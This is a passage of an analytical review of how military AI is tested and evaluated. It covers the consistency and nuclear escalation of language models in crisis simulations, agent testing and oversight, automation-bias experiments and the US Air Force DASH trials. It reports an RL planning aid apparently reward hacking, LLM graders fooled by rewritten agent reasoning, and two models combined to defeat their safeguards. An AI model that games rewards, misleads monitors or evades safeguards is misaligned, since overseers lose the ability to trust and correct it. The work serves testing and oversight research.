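Distribution shift can also develop after fielding, for example when the enemy changes its camouflage. Engineers call this drift. They can look for it by comparing recent images with those used in training and testing, without having to label the recent ones. But the drone must record data that the mission may not require, so designers have to plan for this early. The comparison can also miss important changes. If the enemy starts hiding launchers inside ordinary lorries, the images may look much the same while recall falls sharply, and engineers can detect this only by testing the model on new images with known labels.

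A retrained model may score one point higher on average but ten points lower in rain, so testers should rerun the tests for every condition and every past failure.

### Language models as advisers

Researchers who test language models as advisers often measure whether a model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice, and what changes its advice. They do this because there is no right answer to how a government should respond to a border clash, and experts disagree about it, whereas there is a right answer to whether a vehicle in a photograph is a launcher.

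The first studies to test AI models in simulated military crises date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations and found that most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the decision.

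In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of newer models using about 380,000 answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure, then gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

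A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed for only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for 11% its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

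Full agreement across five runs is a demanding standard. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the probability that five runs agree is

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 33%

An officer who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is the model's usual one, although the 43% figure does not mean that the models answered at random. Asking five times and taking the majority answer would cut the chance of getting this model's less common answer from 20% to about 6%. But this would take longer, and if the usual answer is the bad one, it would make bad advice more likely.

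Two features of the experiment probably increased the variation. The researchers shuffled the order of the options before every run, so the input varied slightly, although the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the escalation list. They also used a setting at which a model picks its words partly at random. Reducing that randomness might have made the answers more uniform, but not necessarily better.

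The models' answers depended more on which country was making the decision than on the added sentences. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may be sensible, since nuclear doctrines differ. The researchers read some of the answers for China closely, and a quarter of those mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

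A model can also be consistent without being safe. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether a group of officers would have agreed more often than the models did, or whether one officer would give the same answer five times. The multiple-choice format also excluded ordinary advice such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

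#### Language and deadlines

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt changes a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power in a contest over a resource, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The first nine rounds were the same in every run, so only the language could explain a difference in the tenth. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allied staffs who ask the same question in their own languages could therefore receive different advice.

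Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A tester who asked only the direct question might wrongly conclude that the models that refused would never give such advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. On each turn, a model declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

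Deadlines appeared to affect the models' results a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while the win rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 100% to 33%. These percentages come from very few games. Working back from the published totals, GPT-5.2's 0% represents four games and its 75% represents eight. The scenarios also differed in what was at stake, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The deadlines existed only within the scenarios, so the models had no less time to compute, whereas in a command post they might. Even so, a test without deadlines could misrepresent the advice a model would give in a real emergency.

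All these experiments used general-purpose models in invented crises. A product with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave better or worse, so its testers would have to repeat the measurements on it.

### AI agents and the problem of many steps

In June 2026 the US Department of Defense announced Agent Network, a system in which AI agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational data and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight." *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) quotes this promise and examines what evidence could support such promises. Official audits may later show whether the department kept its promise.

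An agent is harder to test than a chatbot partly because its errors can build up. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, such as finding a report, reading a position, checking fuel and comparing routes. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the steps are independent and every one must succeed, then

P(all 20 steps succeed) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

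This model underestimates the success rate if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, if some steps do not affect the outcome, or if errors cluster in a few bad runs. If the agent caught and repaired half its mistakes, the rate would rise to 82%. In the extreme case of clustering, where 2% of runs went wrong at every step and the rest were perfect, 98% of tasks would succeed. But the model can overestimate the success rate if testers measured the 98% on short, tidy tasks. Late in a long task, an agent may have a cluttered memory and make more errors per step. Testers therefore need to run whole tasks, because they cannot safely multiply the results of short ones.

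#### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test, and they arrived at eight assumptions in four clusters. For three of the clusters, they propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support:

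| Cluster | What ordinary testing assumes | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability (three assumptions) | Testers can describe the behaviour, the inputs and the connected systems in advance | Commanders rely on the agent only in a stated role and setting; testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer; software checks dangerous actions against written rules |
| Stability (three assumptions) | Repeated trials are comparable, old results stay valid and the goal stays fixed | Testers can separate a real change from normal variation; they can find its cause; corrections reach every affected part in time |
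| Composability (one assumption) | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Testers confirm results on the whole team of agents; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace how errors spread; they can detect behaviour that only the team shows |
| Supervisability (one assumption) | A person can follow the system and step in | None proposed |

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to choose representative tests. For example, an agent that proposes new tasks for units in the field might suggest moving a repair unit between support areas, which is harmless. It might also suggest moving the unit that guards the main force an hour before that force attacks. A conventional test plan might list both as "reassign a unit" and test only one. If testers tried only the repair unit's move, they would learn nothing about the danger of the other.

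Testers can address part of this problem by examining the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. A plan may look sound even though the agent consulted the wrong source or took an action it could not undo. People cannot read thousands of records of these steps, so testers may want a second language model to grade them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such graders useful for exploration but not for certification. Software can block some dangerous actions by rule, without a grader, which is a form of run-time assurance.

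Stability means that earlier test results still describe the current system. For example, an agent might maintain a map of ships for a naval group. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent passes on its memory, which mixes sensor observations with the agent's own inferences, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. By then the agent may also behave differently from how it did when testers approved it, even though nobody has changed the software. Revalidation usually follows a declared software update, so this change would probably not trigger it.

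Testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, periodically give it some of the same live inputs as the agent in service, and compare their answers. But they first have to measure how much the agent's answers vary when nothing has changed, because language models can give different outputs for the same input even at settings that users expect to make them repeatable. Without that baseline, testers might not be able to tell a fault from ordinary variation.

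Composability concerns whether agents that work separately also work as a team. A planning system might assign supply, strike and reconnaissance planning to three separate agents. Each returns a workable plan, but the supply plan assumes that a brigade is still in the north, while the strike plan assumes that it has moved. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this conflict, which arises only when a coordinating agent merges the plans. Human staff officers might have noticed it while talking to one another, but the new system removes those conversations.

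Combining models can also weaken their safeguards. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment was a deliberate attack, not a command-post trial, but it shows why testers need to attack the assembled team. Testers could also plant a known error in one agent's message and check whether the other agents correct it or pass it on.

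Supervisability means that a person can understand what the system is doing and has the time and authority to stop it. If an agent proposes reassigning units all day, an officer must review the proposals as fast as the agent makes them. In a fierce battle, the agent will make more proposals just when the officer has the least time to review them. A high approval rate might mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped reading them. Counting rejections and recording the reasons for them would help to show which explanation is correct.

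Richard and colleagues identify supervision as a problem but do not assess whether existing methods can solve it. Assessing them would require experiments with people, which their collection of test practices does not cover. The omission is serious for a study of command posts because human oversight is half of what programmes such as Agent Network promise.

The rest of the study also has limits. It relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some gaps, and it found interviewees through personal contacts. It inferred most of the difficulties from how agents work, without testing one, and many of the remedies come from recent papers and are ones nobody has tried under military conditions. The study is strongest as an argument about what existing tests can prove, and it does not estimate how often a fielded agent would fail.

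If the argument is right, a single approval before fielding is not enough. Richard and colleagues want test evidence to have an expiry date and an owner accountable for the remaining uncertainty. Commanders would then have to decide repeatedly whether to keep using an agent, including during a campaign, when withdrawing it could harm operations.

### A shared test harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, asked companies to propose an evaluation "harness" for some of this testing, according to the defence journalist Michael Peck. The harness would be a common software frame into which testers could plug any developer's model. The unit wanted the harness to simulate failing networks and stressful conditions, automatically attack models with hostile prompts, and examine agents' work safely. It also asked for results that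 decision-makers could understand and for tests that gave no supplier a built-in advantage.

The harness would have to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, as the US Air Force has done in trials of planning software. Suppose staff officers are right in 80% of cases and a model in 85%. Together they might reach 90% if the officers catch many of the model's mistakes, or only 82% if the officers accept its bad advice and reject some of its good advice. Testers could not work out the combined result from the two separate scores.

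Such comparisons would address the supervision gap that Richard and colleagues leave open. But the notice was a request for proposals, so it shows what the Pentagon thought it lacked, not what it can now measure. A shared set of tests would also bring back the problem of held-out data. If suppliers learn the test questions, they can tune their models to them, and testers will need new questions.

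### AGAMOTTO and the six-hour limit

Few papers report how a planning aid performs against a fixed time limit. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes one under development at the US Army Cyber Institute. The aid takes a small unit's mission from the Army's digital map software, recreates it in a combat simulator and uses reinforcement learning to search for a better course of action. Corbett set a six-hour limit because squad and platoon leaders often have only hours to plan. Six hours is far longer than an air defence crew gets, but short for reinforcement learning, which can take days or weeks.

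In the trial, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a model of a training village in California. Corbett used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed. Early attempts took more than eight hours. He then compared five versions of the training method, and each took 2.6 to 3.8 hours.

None of the five versions produced a plan that met the standard for success, though all five would have passed a test that measured only whether the software finished in time. In three versions, neither side lost anyone. In another, only the friendly squad suffered losses. In the fifth, both sides did.

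The reward scores were also misleading. The three versions in which nobody died had the highest average rewards, between 7.8 and 8.7 points. Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre solution. His list of rewards suggests a more specific explanation, that the software may have been reward hacking. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or 9.5 points for a squad of ten. Each decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and an attempt could last 5,000 steps. If the software made a decision at every step, a squad that kept edging closer without fighting could earn up to 10 points.

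The simulator's soldiers could not take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead, so even a winning plan might have failed on real ground. The software was more successful at the simpler job of replaying a leader's own plan, and could help estimate marching times and firing ranges.

Corbett now proposes to start the search from the leader's own plan instead of from random movements, but he has not yet tested this. He also has not tried AGAMOTTO with the leaders it is meant for. He has planned an in-person study to find out whether the software saves them time and mental effort, which simulated combat cannot show.

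## Laboratory experiments on people using decision aids

Psychologists can test whether operators correct a computer's mistakes, as Patriot's developers assumed, by giving people an aid, planting errors in its advice and counting how many they catch. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the operator catches. Then

uncaught error rate = *e*(1 − *c*)

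If an aid is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator catches four in five of its errors, 1% of cases stay wrong. If time pressure means the operator catches only one in five, 4% stay wrong. Over 1,000 tracks, the same software would then result in 40 wrong labels instead of 10.

Operators can also add errors of their own by rejecting good advice. If *r* is the share of correct advice that they wrongly overrule,

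total error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The human check reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*r*, where *e* is the share of the aid's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the operator catches, and *r* is the share of correct recommendations the operator overrules. With the same aid, an operator who catches 80% of the errors can overrule up to about 4% of the correct recommendations, while the limit for one who catches 20% is about 1%. Above these limits, accepting every recommendation would produce fewer errors.

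### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red, where it stayed for ten seconds. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

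Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unreported events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

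On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Expecting it to make mistakes evidently did not make them check often enough. Those who thought the aid was there to take over the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely reported an engine fire to trained pilots. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

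Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots used to highly computerised cockpits and found that they were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. This complicates accident investigations, which rely partly on what crews say they saw. A crew member may sincerely report that a second source supported the computer's warning when it did not.

### Missile planning against the clock

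The US Navy designed the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile so that operators could redirect it in flight, for example towards an air defence launcher that had just switched on its radar. One strike could involve 128 missiles, too many for one person to compare by hand. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether the computer should also recommend which missile to use.

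In one experiment, 64 students received a paper table of missiles and targets, with the time left to redirect each missile. Each student chose a missile in two scenarios, one with a computer's ranking of the candidate missiles and one without. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking did not take into account, so its first choice was wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking. It did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but they chose the wrong missile more often when its advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The exact p-value is somewhat uncertain because the test was designed for paired answers, while different students appear to have received the right and wrong advice. Wrong advice did not slow the students down, which suggests that few of them stopped to work out why it conflicted with the intelligence.

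Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues varied time pressure in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match missiles with missions and could ask a computer for a plan. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to start again. The change doubled the odds of heavier computer use (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

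The participants' scores did not fall significantly, though a moderate fall could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. Some participants refused to use an algorithm they did not know. Others realised afterwards that they should have used it, but said they had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The participant with the best score under pressure accepted the computer's plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles.

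Asking for more help under pressure is different from accepting bad help. The computer's plans were usually not the best available, but they always met the fixed requirements, so participants had no planted errors to catch. Cummings and Guerlain planted errors but did not vary the deadline. The two experiments support the idea that people rely more on an aid when hurried, but they do not show how much less often they catch its errors. The fall from four in five to one in five is an illustration, and testers would have to measure the actual fall for each system.

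### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the preprint of an article published in 2024, used a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After answering, they usually received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

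Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The estimate for the top of the index is based on few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was around 0.9.

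Switching is also a poor measure of error, because someone who rarely switches may be good at spotting bad advice or may just be stubborn. The results for people who had done badly in practice are a better sign of judgement. Of their switches that changed whether the answer was right, only about half were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

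Most participants were bad at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, the average score was 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, 8.3% of cadets switched to the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% of the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

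These figures leave out people who were wrong from the start and whose mistake the AI then confirmed. They failed to catch its error too. In practice, cadets got 77% of aircraft right and the public 52%. Suppose that their first answers were equally accurate under the time limit, and that nobody left a wrong answer after the AI agreed with it. Then

cadets: 23% wrong at first + 8% who switched = 31% of the AI's errors uncaught

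public: 48% wrong at first + 18% who switched = 66% uncaught

This rough estimate probably overstates both groups' performance, because the practice rounds had no deadline. By the same estimate, about 25 percentage points of the cadets' 35-point advantage come from recognising aircraft better, and only 10 from resisting bad advice. An operator who can do the job without the machine is better able to notice when it is wrong.

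Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets resisted bad advice because of their military and AI education. That is plausible, but the cadets differed from the public sample in other ways too. The public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, and the cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The researchers' statistical model did not find that AI background, attitudes to AI or practice scores significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The experiment therefore does not show which part of a West Point education, if any, helped the cadets resist it.

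The error comparison also excluded the harder rounds, in which one of the aircraft's identifying features was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice by eye. Excluding them was reasonable for measuring bias, but a crew with a failed IFF set and poor data links is similarly unable to check the computer's advice. It could catch very few of the computer's errors even if it distrusts the computer as much as it should.

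Some studies of serving officers measure attitudes instead of errors. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment on what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members doubted the merits of teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the oversight of its use. Such doubts are weak evidence that an officer would catch a wrong label, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also said they needed more than one warning.

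### Good advice that people reject

A crew can also do harm by dismissing correct information, as happened on the USS Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", or failure to follow correct AI advice, in 44% of cases for cadets and 45% for the public. At face value, both groups did not follow much of the correct advice they received.

In most of the 229 cases of "aversion", the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, one would expect about 524 rounds with advice. The researchers' total is 516, so it apparently includes every such round, whether or not the advice was right and whether or not the cadet already agreed with it. If half the advice was right, the 229 cases are almost 90% of the rounds with correct advice. The researchers also caution that their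 measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Skitka's flight task gives a clearer picture, because the aid spoke first and the correct response to every event was known. Aided students responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, so they lost about five. Some of these were probably slips, not deliberate rejections. They also corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors. The two effects almost cancelled out:

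| Who handled the 100 events | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Students without the aid | 83.7 |
| The aid, if someone had followed it every time | 88 |
| Students with the aid | 88.7 |

The team clearly did better than the people working alone but barely better than the aid alone. The experiment used one simple task and student participants, so it can't show whether teams usually do better than the better of the two working alone. However, comparing only the first and last rows would have made the human check look far more useful than it was.

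In the 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong, so people with the aid did better overall. Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract that people without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Still, if each of those six mistakes did twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good. In air defence, where following a wrong label can mean shooting down a friendly aircraft, such a mistake could do much more than twice the harm.

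### Remedies and what they cost

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students doing the flight task alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, a second learned that they must check them, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The first group followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

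This kind of training takes no time during an engagement, which makes it attractive for air defence crews. But the students did the task straight after the lesson, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last for months.

Neither adding the word "verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor adding a second crew member had a measurable effect on either kind of error. The second crew member had multiplication problems to solve and could not press the response buttons, so someone with no other job might catch more. Still, armed forces should not assume that a second person will halve the errors, because both people may be relying on the same prompt.

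Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with. If so, the finding would be more useful for selecting crews than for instructing them.

Confidence displays are meant to help operators judge when to trust an aid. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, made people less than two percentage points more likely to switch their answers. Cadets responded more strongly, switching nearly twice as often after advice from a source with the better description. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not improve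 anyone's answers. A fair test would need a confidence score that was higher when the aid was more likely to be right.

Explanations might help people find an error, but they can also make bad advice more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make people check the output independently. They warn that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust. Explanations also take time to read. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation would take up all ten seconds that participants had for an aircraft.

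Another option is to make operators commit to an answer before they see the aid's, which forces them to pause. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, so its benefit can't be measured from those results. The harm from the delay is easier to estimate. Ten seconds might be acceptable for a Patriot crew that has a minute, but it could take up the entire engagement for a destroyer under attack from a ballistic missile.

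Designers can also stop the computer from recommending a choice. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next Tomahawk prototype would find the missiles able to reach a target but would not rank them. This kept the part of the search that computers do well and removed the recommendation that had misled students, but it also gave up the speed that the ranking had provided. Cummings and Guerlain cite Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft and recommended displays that show the situation over displays that tell pilots what to do, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

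### From students to crews

The catch rates from these experiments can be applied to an aid that gives wrong advice in 5% of cases:

| Group | Wrong advice caught | Cases left wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first flight experiment | 35% | 3.3% |
| Students taught about both kinds of error | 57% | 2.2% |
| Young adults identifying aircraft (estimate) | 34% | 3.3% |
| West Point cadets identifying aircraft (estimate) | 69% | 1.6% |

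All of the groups had some way to check the advice, but none caught as many as four in five of the errors. A trained crew might do better because its members know their equipment and have far more at stake than course credit or the $60 gift certificate that Boussemart and colleagues offered for the best score. It might also do worse, because its members may fear that holding fire will get colleagues killed, which no student had to fear.

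The aids also made errors far more often in the laboratory than they should in service. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen thousands of correct labels may therefore be less likely to question a wrong one than a student who has just seen several wrong labels.

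Measuring how often a crew catches an aid's rare errors would take a long time. By the zero-failure formula, the crew would have to catch 14 errors in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 80% of them. If the aid mislabels one track in 1,000, the crew would need to see about 14,000 tracks to encounter 14 errors. Experimenters can save time by planting more errors, but this also teaches people to expect them. A unit could instead insert an occasional false hostile label into routine exercises over many months, without warning the crew, and record whether anyone noticed before the order to fire.

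## The US Air Force's battle-management trials

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving military personnel in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the participants were air battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft and weapons, so the evidence is closer to real crews than experiments on students are. The tasks take longer than a Patriot crew's decisions. In the second and third trials, people working without AI took roughly 10 to 20 minutes per problem.

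Each trial lasted two weeks and took place in Las Vegas. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the second trial, describes how programmers from six companies and one Air Force team wrote tools on the spot and tried them in 45-minute simulations. Battle managers, often sitting beside the programmers, pointed out faults, and the programmers changed the code. The Air Force asked the reporter not to name the companies. The Air Force chooses the tools' tasks from a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, so each tool handles only a small part of command and control.

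| Trial | Date | Software teams | Task | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | April 2025 | 4 companies, 1 military | Recommend possible, permissible and desirable actions against an object | US and Canadian |
| DASH-2 | July 2025 | 6 companies, 1 military | Rank the available weapons for a target | US Air Force |
| DASH-3 | September 2025 | 6 companies, 1 military | Propose full courses of action | US, Canadian and British |
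| MASH | May 2026 | 6 companies, 1 military | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force |
| Latest DASH | July 2026 | Companies and military, number not given | Recommend actions and propose courses of action | US Air Force and Space Force |

The official accounts come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force wing that runs the site. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools in DASH-1 cut the average decision time to a seventh. The software answered more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". This means it produced less than one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem answered, so much of the gain came from answering more problems.

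Battle managers in DASH-1 worked first without the tools, then with them on similar scenarios. They had more practice by the second round, which may explain part of the improvement. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

The Air Force has not published scoring rules for any of the trials. In DASH-1, a recommendation had to respect limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available. In DASH-3, officials reported "viability and tactical validity", which presumably means that forces could carry out a plan and that it made military sense. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, but how graders weighed these factors is unknown.

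### Ten plans in eight seconds

Two months after DASH-2, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, told reporters that the software had generated 10 courses of action in about eight seconds. Human staff had generated three in about 16 minutes. That is 400 times as many plans per minute for the software, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

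In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. A battle manager who knows the weapon and has looked at the weather could catch this, but someone who only checks that the weapon is in range would probably approve the plan.

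The official account is more positive. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

These accounts can both be true. Claude judged the software's plans by whether they would work, while Henley compared the software with people, who also make mistakes. If people and software each got 30% of their plans wrong, about one of three human plans would be bad, as would about three of ten machine plans. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate in DASH-2, so "on par" could mean that both did well or both did badly.

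The improvement to over 90% is also a prediction, since the Air Force reported no rerun with the corrected tool. Still, it reveals something about the errors. If one change would have cut the invalid share from 30% to under 10%, a single fault caused more than two-thirds of the bad recommendations. Ten options from one tool are then a poor safeguard. If errors were independent, the chance that all ten were invalid would be

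0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%

A tool that ignores cloud, however, could recommend an infrared weapon ten times in a row.

The speed figures do not agree either. Claude's figures imply that the software finished a batch of plans 120 times as fast as people and offered about three times as many. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many. A battle manager at the trial said the process took about ten minutes without the software. The officials may have been describing different tools or timing different parts of the work, so neither speed-up is reliable enough to quote as the result of DASH-2.

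### The checking burden

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of 6,000 were invalid, people would have to screen out 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds. The 30% rate is illustrative, because the 70% figure it is based on may belong to a different tool. Reading all 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours.

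Nobody would work that way, because the tools ranked their recommendations. A battle manager could start at the top and stop at the first proposal that passed a check. Suppose 70% of proposals are valid wherever they stand in the ranking, errors are independent and each check takes two minutes. The battle manager would need 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 checks on average, so

time to a usable plan ≈ 8 seconds + 1.4 × 2 minutes ≈ 3 minutes

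Three minutes is about five times as fast as 16 minutes, which is a large gain but far less than 120 or 400 times. Checking takes up about 95% of the three minutes, so faster software would save almost no time. It would help if more of the software's proposals were valid or if they were easier to check.

The calculation assumes that the checker catches every bad plan. Let *e* again be the share of invalid proposals and *c* the share of those that the person catches. If the person never rejects a valid plan, then

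share of accepted plans that are bad = *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

With *e* at 30%, about 8% of the plans a checker accepts would be bad if the checker catches four in five bad proposals, and about 26% if the checker catches only one in five. The Air Force has not published how often people caught bad proposals in any of the trials, although the final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using the tools.

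### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third trial set broader problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, they included planning an air strike, redirecting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, compared with under a minute for the software, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard.

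Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in a later interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The trial used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data that operators know, so that companies could take part without security clearance for their software. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered some of it.

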